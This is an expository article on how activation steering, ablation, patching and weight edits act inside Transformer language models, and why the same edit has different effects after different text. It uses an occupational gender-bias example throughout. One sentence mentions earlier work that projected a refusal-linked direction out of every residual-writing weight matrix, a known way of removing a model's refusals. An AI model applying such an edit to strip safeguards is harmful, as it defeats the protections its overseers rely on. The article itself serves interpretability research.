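# Activation interventions in Transformer language models: why the same change has different effects after different text

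## What it means to change an activation and to predict the result

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a design from 2017 that represents each piece of text as a vector (a long list of numbers) and revises those vectors layer by layer. An intervention shifts or overwrites these vectors while the model runs, or makes a lasting edit to the stored numbers that produce them. Researchers then look at how the prediction changes. Some intervene to find out which part of a model produces a behaviour, others to correct the behaviour without retraining the model. Both groups need to know what an intervention will do after text they have not tried, which is hard to predict in a Transformer.

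Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, pose the problem with a very short text. After "The CEO believes that", a model gives "he" a higher probability than "she". Swap "CEO" for "nurse" and the preference flips, so the word "CEO" looks like the source. One would therefore like to change something about "CEO" once and have the preference disappear in every sentence where the word turns up. But by the time a Transformer predicts the pronoun, it has mixed "CEO" with the words around it, and Hewitt and colleagues argue that almost any intervention then has complicated effects that depend on those words. (Their own answer was the Backpack, a language model built around fixed vectors for each word.)

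Newer models still have the bias. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the open model OLMo 3 write short narratives about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. Three further stages of training raised the odds of a female character to 2.3, then 2.8, then 3.1 times those of the base model, which had only had the basic next-word training. The base model's stereotypes about particular occupations persisted through these stages. The default gender also differs between models. A table in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) includes some that choose "he" even for "nurse".

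### The parts of a Transformer

A Transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It predicts the next token from the tokens it has read so far, which are called the prefix. Every token in the vocabulary has a stored vector, its embedding. The model looks up the embedding of each token in the prefix, then updates the vector at each position at every layer. The vector for one position at one layer is a hidden activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) experiments on Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and activations with 4,096 entries each.

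Layers do their updating by addition. With $h_\ell$ for the activation at some position after layer $\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + A_\ell + F_\ell,$$

where $A_\ell$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $F_\ell$ that of its feed-forward block. The running sum is the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

Attention is where positions exchange information. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one attention head (a block has several, and adds up their outputs) at position $i$ as a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones, which in column-vector form is

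$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, M h_j .$$

Here $M$ is a learned matrix, and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are non-negative and sum to one. The model computes new weights for every prefix by comparing the activation at $i$ with those at the earlier positions. After "The CEO believes that", the model computes its prediction from the activation at "that", so "CEO" affects the prediction only through contextual mixing, in which attention carries information from one position to another.

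The feed-forward block handles each position separately. It multiplies the activation $h$ by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix: $F = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}} h)$. Because $\phi$ is nonlinear, the same change to $h$ can change $F$ a lot from one starting point and not at all from another.

Before each block, modern models also normalise. Layer normalisation subtracts from $h$ the mean $\mu$ of its own entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale and offset: $\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}\odot s + b$. (Llama 2 uses a variant that skips the subtraction.) One more normalisation comes at the very end. With it included, as in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the output step is

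$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L), \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}} .$$

The matrix $W_U$ turns the last activation into a score $z_w$, called a logit, for each token $w$ in the vocabulary. The softmax, the formula on the right, then turns the logits into probabilities.

A single logit means little by itself, since adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, which is $e$ raised to that difference. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the prefix "The nurse said that", where "he" has a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. The ratio is 0.14, so the logit of "he" is about 2.0 below the logit of "she".

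### Ways to intervene

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) writes an intervention on activations as a function $T$ inserted between two layers. The model computes the activation $h$ as usual, then $T(h)$ replaces $h$ as the input to the remaining layers. Intervention methods differ in the function they use for $T$.

The simplest choice is to add a fixed vector,
$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$
where $\alpha$ sets the strength. When $v$ is meant to shift behaviour in a chosen direction, it is called a steering vector. A common way to compute one, which Braun studies, is to take the average activation on examples that show a behaviour and subtract the average on examples that show its opposite. The same $v$ is used for every prefix, regardless of $h$.

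Scaling replaces the activation $h$ with $h' = (1+c)\,h$, so the size of the change is proportional to the size of the activation. Setting $c=-1$ sets the activation to zero. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) uses a separate $c$ for each entry of the activation, on the grounds that adding a constant vector ignores how much activations vary between inputs.

Projecting out a direction removes the activation's component along it. For an activation $h$ and a vector $u$ of length one,
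$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u .$$
*SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, lists this as directional ablation. For a fixed $u$, the amount removed, $h\cdot u$, varies with the prefix. An activation with no component along $u$ is unchanged.

Activation patching replaces the activation with one from the same place in the network when the model processes a different text: $h' = \tilde h$. The replacement can also be an average over many texts, a vector of zeros, or the activation from a run on a noisy input, although Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and noise may push the model into states it never reaches on real text. A narrower form replaces only the component along one direction $u$: $h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u + (\tilde h\cdot u)\,u$.

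Lasting edits change the model's stored parameters, so no intervention is needed at run time. One such edit removes the component along a unit vector $u$ from the embedding $e$ of a single word, giving $e' = e - (e\cdot u)\,u$. Hewitt and colleagues did this to profession words in an ordinary Transformer for comparison, with $u$ in the direction of the embedding of "he" minus that of "she". Another edit replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W' = W - u u^{\top} W$, which guarantees that the matrix's output has no component along $u$. *WAQS* (2026) describes earlier work that applied this edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, with $u$ a direction tied to a behaviour such as refusing requests.

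Changing a weight matrix also changes activations. If the matrix $W$ changes by $\delta W$, its output on an input $x$ shifts by $\delta W x$, which is the same as adding a vector that depends on $x$. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) builds a theory of steering on this link, but its equivalence holds only to first order and may fail when the change is large.

*WAQS* calls the older weight edits input-independent because they add or remove the same direction whatever the text. The term describes the edit, not its effect. The edited embedding of "CEO" is also the same stored vector in every sentence, but its effect on the pronoun can differ from sentence to sentence.

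### Measuring the effect

Take a prefix $x$ and run the model twice, once as it is and once with the intervention. With $z_w(x)$ for the logit of token $w$ in the unedited run and $z'_w(x)$ in the edited one, the effect is

$$\Delta_w(x) = z'_w(x) - z_w(x).$$

For the CEO problem, the useful quantity is the effect on the gap between "he" and "she", which is $\Delta_{\text{he}}(x) - \Delta_{\text{she}}(x)$. Braun scores steering in the same way, by measuring how much the vector changes the gap between the answer that fits the target behaviour and the answer that doesn't.

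Vig and colleagues point out that a model can run on the same text with and without an intervention, whereas a patient either took a drug or did not. We can therefore observe the effect on a single prefix directly, while a medical trial can only compare groups. The prefix must be the same in both runs. Once the edited model produces a different word, the two runs are continuing different texts, and a comparison of their later logits mixes the effect of the intervention with the effect of the new wording.

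### Average, constant-sign and computable effects

Observing an effect after the fact is easy. Predicting it is harder, and "predictable" can mean at least three things.

The average effect is the mean of $\Delta_w(x)$ over many prefixes. It is what most evaluations report, and it can hide a lot. Suppose somebody edits "CEO" to shrink the gap between "he" and "she", and tests two prefixes (the numbers are invented):

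| Prefix | Gap before | Gap after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The CEO believes that" | 4.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| "After the merger, the CEO said that" | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |

After "The CEO believes that", the edit changes the odds for "he" from 55:1 to even, which removes the bias. After the merger sentence, it raises the odds from 2.7:1 to 7.4:1, which makes the bias worse. The average effect on the log-odds is −1.5. If four in five prefixes behaved like the first and the rest like the second, the average would be −3.0. That would look like a clear success, although the edit would still make the bias worse after one in five prefixes.

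An edit has a constant-sign effect on a logit if it never raises the logit after one prefix and lowers it after another. Formally, either $\Delta_w(x) \ge 0$ after every prefix or $\Delta_w(x) \le 0$ after every prefix. The same definition applies to the gap between two logits. It restricts only the direction of the effect, so an effect of zero everywhere satisfies it. An edit can have a constant-sign effect on each of two logits but not on the gap between them. For example, an edit that always lowers the logits of both "he" and "she" may widen the gap after one text and narrow it after another. Similarly, a token's probability can rise when its logit falls, because "he" becomes more likely if the other tokens' logits fall further.

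An effect is computable if one can work out $\Delta_w(x)$ from the unedited run and a description of the edit, without running the edited model. Suppose the edit multiplies the final activation, after the last normalisation, by $1+c$. Every logit is then multiplied by $1+c$, so the effect on a gap is $c$ times the original gap. With $c=-0.5$, a gap of 4 falls by 2 and a gap of −2 rises by 1. A computable effect can therefore have different signs after different prefixes.

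Some edits have both properties but don't solve the CEO problem. For example, adding a fixed vector to the final activation, after the last normalisation, changes each logit by the same known amount after every prefix. A vector chosen to raise the logit of "she" relative to "he" would also do so after "The nurse said that" and "My father said that". The CEO problem is difficult because the change must be specific to one word and still have a predictable effect.

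Being able to forecast an effect well doesn't mean being able to compute it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to say whether patching an activation will change the most likely answer to a factual prompt. The trained models do better than untrained ones, which mostly guess at random, and Qwen3-8B predicts the effects of patches to itself better than other models do. But the models learn to make these forecasts from the outcomes of edited runs, and any one forecast can be wrong.

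### Why it matters for explaining and for editing

Someone explaining a model wants to say why it made a particular prediction. An average effect shows only a tendency, for instance that a component usually favours "he" after profession words, and the sentence being explained may be an exception. If the effect always has the same sign, the explainer can state its direction in that sentence without testing it, and if the effect can be computed, they can also state its size.

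Prediction can also test explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) is based on the idea that a good explanation helps an observer predict how a model will behave when something in its input changes. Observers may use tools that describe activations, but not steering or patching, because an observer who could intervene might approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result. The definition of a computable effect rules out running the edited model for the same reason.

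*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) shows how precise such a prediction can be. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to track a state through a sequence of moves, writing down each state as it went. They then changed the internal activation for one written state and left the visible text alone. Because the rules of the task are known, they could predict the next state from the altered state and the next move. The model's output matched this prediction in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% when the edit used a random direction of the same rank. Swapping the next move changed the result accordingly, which is good evidence that the model was computing from the altered state. A different answer alone would have been much weaker evidence, because a steering vector can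 change an answer without recreating the activation the model would normally use.

Hewitt (2024), in *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, writes that a repair to a language model should fix the problem and leave everything else unchanged. Hewitt compares language models with the Intel Pentium chips of the 1990s that got certain divisions wrong. Engineers traced the errors to one faulty component, and later chips did not have the fault. In most neural networks, by contrast, changing any parameter or activation could in principle alter the network's behavior on new inputs in almost any way.

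An average effect may be enough for an editor who only cares about overall rates, such as the share of "he" across a million generated biographies, but it doesn't reliably predict what the edit will do to the next user's text. With a constant-sign effect on the gap, the editor knows the edit will never push the pronoun the wrong way, though it may do too little, or overshoot and create the opposite bias. Choosing the right strength also requires knowing the size of the effect. A computable effect gives that size for each prefix and every token in the vocabulary, including "he" and "she", so the editor can see side effects on the next prediction before changing the model.

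## How a change travels through the network to the prediction

Suppose somebody adds a vector $d$ to the activation at "CEO" in the prefix "The CEO believes that". Attention must carry the change to "that" before it can affect the predicted pronoun. The change then passes through feed-forward blocks and normalisation on its way to the logits. Nearly every part of the network rescales or reshapes the change in a way that depends on the rest of the text.

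### Two routes through attention

Leave normalisation aside for now, and write $j$ for the position of "CEO" and $i$ for the position of "that". An attention head computes a query vector $q_i = W_Q h_i$ at position $i$ and a key vector $k_n = W_K h_n$ at every position $n$ up to $i$. It compares them to get scores, then turns the scores into weights:

$$s_{in} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_n}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad a_{in} = \frac{e^{s_{in}}}{\sum_{r\le i} e^{s_{ir}}},$$

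where $m$ is the number of entries in a key. The head's output at $i$ is the weighted sum of the vectors $M h_n$, which are the values.

Adding $d$ to $h_j$ changes the value at "CEO" from $Mh_j$ to $Mh_j + Md$. It also changes the key at "CEO", which shifts the score by $\delta = q_i\cdot W_K d/\sqrt{m}$. If the weight on "CEO" was $a$ before the edit, it is now

$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{\delta}}{1-a+a\,e^{\delta}},$$

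which for small $\delta$ is an increase of about $a(1-a)\,\delta$. The weights still have to sum to one, so the other positions lose weight in proportion to what they had. The head's output therefore changes by exactly

$$\Delta o_i = a'\,Md + (a'-a)\,(Mh_j - \bar o),$$

where $\bar o$ is the average of the values at the other positions, weighted by the attention they had before the edit.

The term with $Md$ is the value route. It always adds the same vector, scaled by an attention weight that depends on the prefix. The rest is the key route, where $d$ matters only through $\delta$. The key route adds to the output a multiple of the difference between the old value at "CEO" and the values of the other words, so it can push the prediction in a direction unrelated to $d$.

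In an example with invented numbers, a head splits its attention equally between "CEO" and one other word, and its output adds directly to the gap between the logits of "he" and "she". Before attention weighting, the value at "CEO" contributes +2 to that gap. An edit meant to reduce the bias lowers this to +1, but it also raises the attention score of "CEO" by 1, so the weight on "CEO" goes from 0.5 to 0.731. (The approximation $a(1-a)\delta$ for the change in weight would give 0.75.) The other word could be "merger", which contributes nothing to the gap, or "actress", which contributes −2.

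| Other word | Gap before | Gap after | Gap after, with weights held at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "merger" (0) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| "actress" (−2) | 0.00 | +0.19 | −0.50 |

Next to "merger", the edit reduces the gap by about half as much as it would if the attention weights were fixed. Next to "actress", it pushes the gap towards "he". The edit makes "CEO" less male, but it also makes the head attend more to "CEO" and less to "actress", which had kept the gap at zero. In this example, the edit pushes the gap towards "he" whenever the other word contributes less than about −1.16.

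With the weights held at 0.5, the change is −0.5 in both cases. Attention weights are never negative, so the effect through the value route of a single head can vary in strength but can't change sign. The effect through the key route can change sign, and it is largest when attention is evenly split, since $a(1-a)$ is largest at $a=0.5$. If the head attends only to "CEO", the key route has no effect because there is no weight left to take from other words.

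Once the change reaches position $i$, it also alters the query $q_i$ in the next layer. This changes the scores of all earlier positions, including those whose activations the edit did not change.

### Feed-forward units

Write $\Delta h$ for whatever change arrives at position $i$. The feed-forward block's output then changes by

$$\Delta F = W_{\text{out}}\left[\phi(W_{\text{in}}h + W_{\text{in}}\Delta h) - \phi(W_{\text{in}}h)\right].$$

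Suppose a unit's activation function $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\Delta h$ raises the unit's input by 2. If the input was −3, it becomes −1 and the output stays at 0. If it was −1, it becomes 1 and the output rises by 1. If it was 1, it becomes 3 and the output rises by 2. The prefix determines the original input, so the same change can have different effects after different prefixes.

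A unit like this never responds in the wrong direction, but the whole block can, because different prefixes switch on different units, which write different vectors. Newer models use gated units, and even a single gated unit can reverse. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists the formulas for versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. In all four, a unit computes two numbers from the activation, $g$ and $u$, and outputs $\phi(g)\,u$. In three of them, $\phi(g)$ is $g$ times the logistic function of $g$, so raising $g$ from 1 to 2 raises $\phi(g)$ from 0.73 to 1.76. That change raises the unit's output by 1.03 if $u$ is 1 and lowers it by 1.03 if $u$ is −1.

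How much this matters in real models is less clear. A purely linear block would pass on the same change after every prefix, and many blocks are close to linear on ordinary text, as Balogh (2026) found in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*. Balogh replaced one feed-forward block at a time with the best-fitting linear map and measured how much perplexity rose (higher perplexity means worse text prediction). In GPT-2 Medium, the increase ranged from 1.6% to 12.3% across layers. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the first block raised perplexity by 513%.

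The exceptions depend on context, not on the word. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the full nonlinear block at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium. Of the 149 that appeared in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still needed it, and 40 did better with the linear map. So one can't list the words for which the block is safe to treat as linear. The fits also describe activations from unedited runs, and a large added vector may take a unit well outside the range of those activations.

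### Normalisation and the logits

Apart from learned scales and a constant factor, the normalisation in Llama-style models divides an activation by its length. A change of length 1 at right angles to an activation of length 10 has a length of about 0.10 after normalisation. If the activation has length 20, the change is reduced to about 0.05. A change in the same direction as the activation disappears, because dividing by the new length cancels it. How much of a fixed vector remains after normalisation therefore depends on the length and direction of the activation it is added to.

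The final normalisation has one more consequence. Let $S$ be the factor by which it divides in the unedited run and $S'$ the factor in the edited run, and let $u_w$ be the row of $W_U$ for token $w$, with the learned scale included. If the last activation changes by $\Delta h_L$, the logit changes by

$$\Delta_w = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right) z_w + \frac{u_w\cdot\Delta h_L}{S'} .$$

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) derives an equivalent formula for removing an attention head. The term on the right is the effect expected from the vector itself. The term on the left rescales the existing logit, so it depends on how strongly the model predicted $w$ before the change.

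Suppose an edit makes the last activation slightly shorter, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, and suppose the added vector would lower a logit by 0.5 at the old scale. Rescaling adds 2% to the original logit and turns the 0.5 decrease into 0.51. A logit of 15 therefore changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, while a logit of 30 changes by 0.60 − 0.51 = +0.09, so the edit raises the larger logit even though the vector alone would lower it. The rescaling matters much less for the gap between the "he" and "she" logits, since gaps are usually small. It adds only 0.08 to a gap of 4.

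The softmax then turns logits into probabilities. If only one logit changes, by $\Delta$, the token's probability $p$ becomes $p\,e^{\Delta}/(1-p+p\,e^{\Delta})$, the same formula as for the attention weight. With $\Delta = 1$, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.73, but a probability of 0.01 rises only to 0.027. In percentage points, the edit therefore looks strong after one prefix and negligible after the other. The odds rise by a factor of 2.7 in both cases, so measuring in logits removes this last source of variation. It does not remove the variation caused by the softmax inside attention, because later layers build on that softmax's output.

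### Many layers, many positions, then new text

One layer after the edit, the activations at "CEO", "believes" and "that" may all differ from the unedited run. In the next layer, the queries, keys and values at all these positions change together. A change can go through each block or bypass it along the residual stream. An edit before the first layer of a 32-layer model has 64 blocks ahead of it, which gives $2^{64}$ possible paths, about 18 billion billion, without counting heads and positions. An edit before the last layer has only two blocks ahead, which gives four paths.

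Differences between prefixes multiply along each of these paths. If a head gives the edited word a weight of 0.6 after one prefix and 0.2 after another, and the receiving activation is twice as long after the second, then the vector's contribution relative to that activation is six times as large after the first. A gated unit later in the path can then flip the sign of the effect after one of the prefixes.

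Measurements show that early components act mostly through later ones. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the direct and total effects of changing a component in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. The direct effect is the change in a logit when everything downstream keeps its old output, and the total effect is the change when everything downstream can respond. On 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of an early layer had a large total effect and almost no direct effect. For the last few layers, nearly all of the effect was direct.

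The effect of a late edit is easier to predict, but the edit may do nothing. After the last attention block, no change at "CEO", however large, can reach the prediction at "that". A late edit works only at the position that produces the prediction, and there it is no longer specific to the word "CEO".

During text generation, each token the model chooses becomes part of the input for later predictions. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "he" from 0.55 to 0.45 and raises "she" from 0.45 to 0.55. If the edited and unedited models use the same random draws, they choose the same pronoun 90% of the time. In the remaining 10%, the two texts diverge. If the models instead always choose the likelier pronoun, the edit changes the text every time. The same edit never changes the pronoun after a prefix where it lowers "he" from 0.85 to 0.75, because "he" is still likelier.

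The sampled pronoun also enters the network at the first layer, so it goes through every block, even if the edit was late and went through only a couple. Every later position can still attend to the edited activation at "CEO", so both the edit and the new pronoun can affect later predictions.

### How much context gets mixed in

These formulas matter because the activation at a word does not stay close to the word's own embedding, as early measurements showed. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how similar the activations of the same word were in different sentences, using three models, including GPT-2 and BERT (a model that reads text in both directions). The similarity fell in higher layers of all three models. In the last layer of GPT-2, the activations of two occurrences of the same word were hardly more alike than those of two random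 words.

Ethayarajh also measured how well a single fixed vector could stand in for all of a word's activations. On average, the best such vector explained less than 5% of the variance at any layer of any model, after subtracting what one vector explains for a random assortment of words. This correction matters for GPT-2, whose activations all point in similar directions. Without it, one vector explains around 30% of the variance in most layers, about as much as it does for random words. Words like "the" and "of" varied the most between sentences, even though they have few meanings, so the variation seems to come from the range of contexts they appear in and not from ambiguity.

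Balogh's figures for GPT-2 Medium support the same conclusion. The token's embedding has a length of about 3.1, while the sum of everything the network has added to it has a length of 6.3 at layer 1 and 9.7 at layer 23. This sum tends to point away from the embedding, with a cosine of about −0.35. These figures somewhat overstate the role of context, because the sum includes what feed-forward blocks compute from the word itself.

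Other work looks at where the contents of an activation come from. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each activation in BERT. A token's share of its own activation fell steadily with depth, but it usually remained the largest single contributor, and most of the rest came from nearby words. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers* looked at one attention block at a time instead. More precisely, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) defines a mixing ratio

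$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other positions}\rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other positions}\rVert + \lVert \text{part from position } i\rVert}$$

and finds it well below 0.5 in BERT-like models, because the residual stream preserves so much of what was there before.

Mixing can still be strong overall. If each of 12 layers took 20% from other positions, and none of it came back, only $0.8^{12}$, or about 7%, of the final activation would come from the original word. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) accounts for this build-up more carefully by splitting each attention block's output into one vector per input token and summing over all the paths by which a token can reach a given activation.

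Such measures are incomplete for planning an edit. Attention weights alone are a poor guide, because Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more tokens than a head's values have entries (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights generally produce the same output. A better method is to remove a word and measure the effect on the others. But removing the word's whole activation also changes its key and query, so *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) sets only the value to zero and leaves the attention weights unchanged. This cleanly measures how much each position takes from the word, but it omits the route through the key, which reversed the sign in the "actress" example.

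Mixing is easier to predict in some heads than in others. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, six of the twelve heads spread their attention over roughly the last 50 tokens, with weights that decay with distance. They average over so many words that the softmax denominator barely changes from one ordinary text to the next. Their combined output is close to a sum of fixed vectors, one per token, with weights that depend mainly on distance. This makes it possible to predict roughly when certain first-layer units will fire, such as a unit for religious text, without running the model, although the individual values are noisy. Three other heads in the same layer attend mostly to the last five tokens, and their denominators vary a lot from word to word.

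Deeper layers bring in more distant words. *LIG* (2026) gives an example from a 12-layer model, using a sentence about a firm's falling profits. At the first layer, nearly all contributions come from a token itself and its neighbours. Around layer 4, the activations for the phrase about the firm's drop in net profit take in a good deal from "a decline of 19%", much later in the sentence. (The model in this example evidently reads in both directions. GPT-style models can only use earlier words.)

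An edit also has to come at the right time. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) tested Gemma 2 9B on questions whose answers depend on a cue in the prompt. Some prompts mention a fishing rod and then a bank, and ask whether the bank is a geographical feature. Others say that a soldier is somebody's grandmother and ask whether the soldier is a woman. Adding unrelated sentences made the model much worse at answering these questions.

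The researchers explain this as a race between two processes. The activation at "bank" has to take in information from the cue, and the question has to take in information from that activation. If the second process happens too early, the question gets the wrong meaning. To test this, the researchers blocked attention to the cue in five layers at a time. Blocking it in early layers reduced accuracy, but this stopped mattering about halfway through the network. Blocking attention to the unrelated sentences raised accuracy, again only in the first half. Copying the activation at "bank" from a later layer back into an earlier one also helped. The researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted a success if any pair worked, which inflates the success rate, but making many attempts with random noise instead helped far less.

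An edit to "CEO" in the second half of such a model may therefore come too late, even though many attention blocks remain. The unrelated sentences also made "bank" take on the right meaning at a later layer. If that holds more generally, an edit at a fixed layer reaches the word at a different stage of processing in a short text than in a cluttered one.

### Later layers push back

Removing a component's output $c$ is the same as adding $d = -c$, so removal experiments show how a network responds to one kind of added vector. In these experiments, later layers often undo part of the change. When McGrath and colleagues replaced an attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often raised its own contribution to the correct answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where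 the response was strongest, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Seventy per cent is an average, and individual tokens vary a lot. Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several models on ordinary text, including a million tokens for the Pythia models. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. For some heads, the repair was far smaller than the lost direct effect on some tokens and larger on others. When it was larger, removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, there was no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit after removal.

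Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, replacing its output with output from other text made the last activation shorter 91% of the time. Setting the output to zero shortened it every time. When the activation is shorter, the normalisation divides by a smaller number, which scales up all the remaining logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate this part of the repair at about 30% of a head's direct effect, but treat the number as rough because the ratios are so erratic.

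Another part of the repair comes from a few feed-forward units that normally counteract the head and stop doing so once it is removed. The units differ from text to text. For a head just before the last feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, no single unit was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. These units may also be missing from a list of the components that matter in the unedited model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a set of important components, looks for others whose importance has risen, and finds components that had seemed weak.

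Similar opposition occurs even when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine between the two layers' additions is about −0.2, which is far from what chance would produce for vectors with thousands of entries. GPT-2 and Phi don't show the pattern.

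To check that one layer responds to the other, the researchers scaled a layer's output up and down before the next layer received it. The next layer's opposition to that output grew almost linearly with the scale. They then used a linear approximation to find which directions the next layer acts on. Many of the strongest directions in a layer's output had a response near −1, so the next layer cancels them almost entirely. Others had a response near +0.5, so a vector $d$ becomes about $1.5d$. Since the approximation applies to one token in one text, a direction that the next layer cancels in one place may survive in another.

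The amount of correction also depends on the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted an average of 12.4 corrections across the layers at a line break and 7.6 at the word "sustainability". The count rose by about one for every thousand tokens of preceding context. Steering often needs large vectors, up to ten times the highest natural value in one earlier study. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that correction may be the reason, since it starts to weaken once a layer's output is more than doubled, but they didn't test this on steering.

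All this makes compensation look like a reaction to damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it is nothing of the kind. They gave four models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise identical. In each model they found one or two feed-forward units, the core, that carried more than half of the effect on the model's verdict. Instead of removing the core's signal, they varied it on a scale $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the core has its normal value, at $-1$ it has the value from the opposite statement, and at $0$ it is halfway between. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict was close to a straight line:

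$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda .$$

Of the 81 later components the researchers examined, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope counteracts the core all the time. In Gemma 2, one such component contributed −2.1 to the correct verdict in the unedited model, and this rose to +3.9 as the researchers pushed the core's signal in the opposite direction. Removing the core therefore also removes this counteraction, which looks like repair even though nothing new has to switch on.

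This also explains some of the scatter in removal experiments. Suppose a core unit has the value 3 on one statement and −3 on its opposite. Setting it to zero puts it halfway between the two, at $\lambda = 0$. If the values are 3 and 1, setting it to zero puts it at $\lambda = -2$, well past its value on the opposite statement. Both edits lower the unit from 3 to 0, but the second is three times as large relative to the difference between the unit's two values.

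If compensation generally follows straight lines, it should be much easier to predict than Rushing and Nanda thought. Lines fitted at three settings explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the settings in between, depending on the model. The size of a slope also correlated with how closely the weights of the two components line up, so one can partly predict it without running the model. But the lines describe averages over several hundred statement pairs from a single true-or-false task, and individual prompts could differ widely. The lines also hold only between $\lambda = -1$ and $1$. Beyond that range the response levels off, and strong steering vectors may well push a model there.

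## What an intervention on one prompt shows about the model

Suppose editing the activation at "CEO" makes "he" less likely after "The CEO believes that". This is good evidence that the edit caused the change, because the runs with and without the edit are otherwise identical. But the result covers only one prefix, and the same edit may have a different effect after another. A general claim about the model requires tests on other prefixes.

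### Activation patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one activation with its saved counterpart, and checks how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this at every layer shows where the replacement affects the prediction.

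The choice of the second prompt determines which activations patching can find. The Louvre prompt changes only the landmark, so patching finds activations that carry information about the landmark. With an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, it would instead find activations that carry information about the language. Some component may make the model answer with a place name, but it does the same thing in the Colosseum and Louvre runs, so swapping its output changes nothing. A positive result therefore supports only the claim that this activation carries some of the difference between these two prompts and that later layers respond to it.

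Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If two heads can each supply the answer alone, restoring either one brings the answer back, but breaking only one doesn't change the answer because the other still works. Later layers can also hide a component's role by compensating when it is broken.

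*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that using different metrics or ways of corrupting the prompt could also lead to different conclusions about the same model. Even when these choices are settled, patching can support conclusions only about the kind of prompts tested, according to Heimersheim and Nanda.

### Freezing attention around one prompt

Patching tests one replacement at a time. Another approach simplifies the whole network around a single prompt to calculate the effects of many changes at once.

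Run the model on the prompt, then treat its attention weights $a_{ij}$ as constants. Do the same with the numbers by which each normalisation divides. If you now add a vector $d$ to the activation at position $j$, a head's output at position $i$ changes by exactly $a_{ij}Md$. The key route has gone, and only the value route remains. Leaving feed-forward blocks aside, the change that reaches position $i$ some layers later is

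$$\Delta h_i = \sum_p \pi_p\, d,$$

where $p$ runs over all the paths from the edited activation to $h_i$. Each $\pi_p$ is a product of fixed matrices, with a factor $a_{ij}M$ for every step through a head (including the frozen normalisation) and no change for a step along the residual stream. Everything is linear, so the contributions of different paths, and of different edits, add up.

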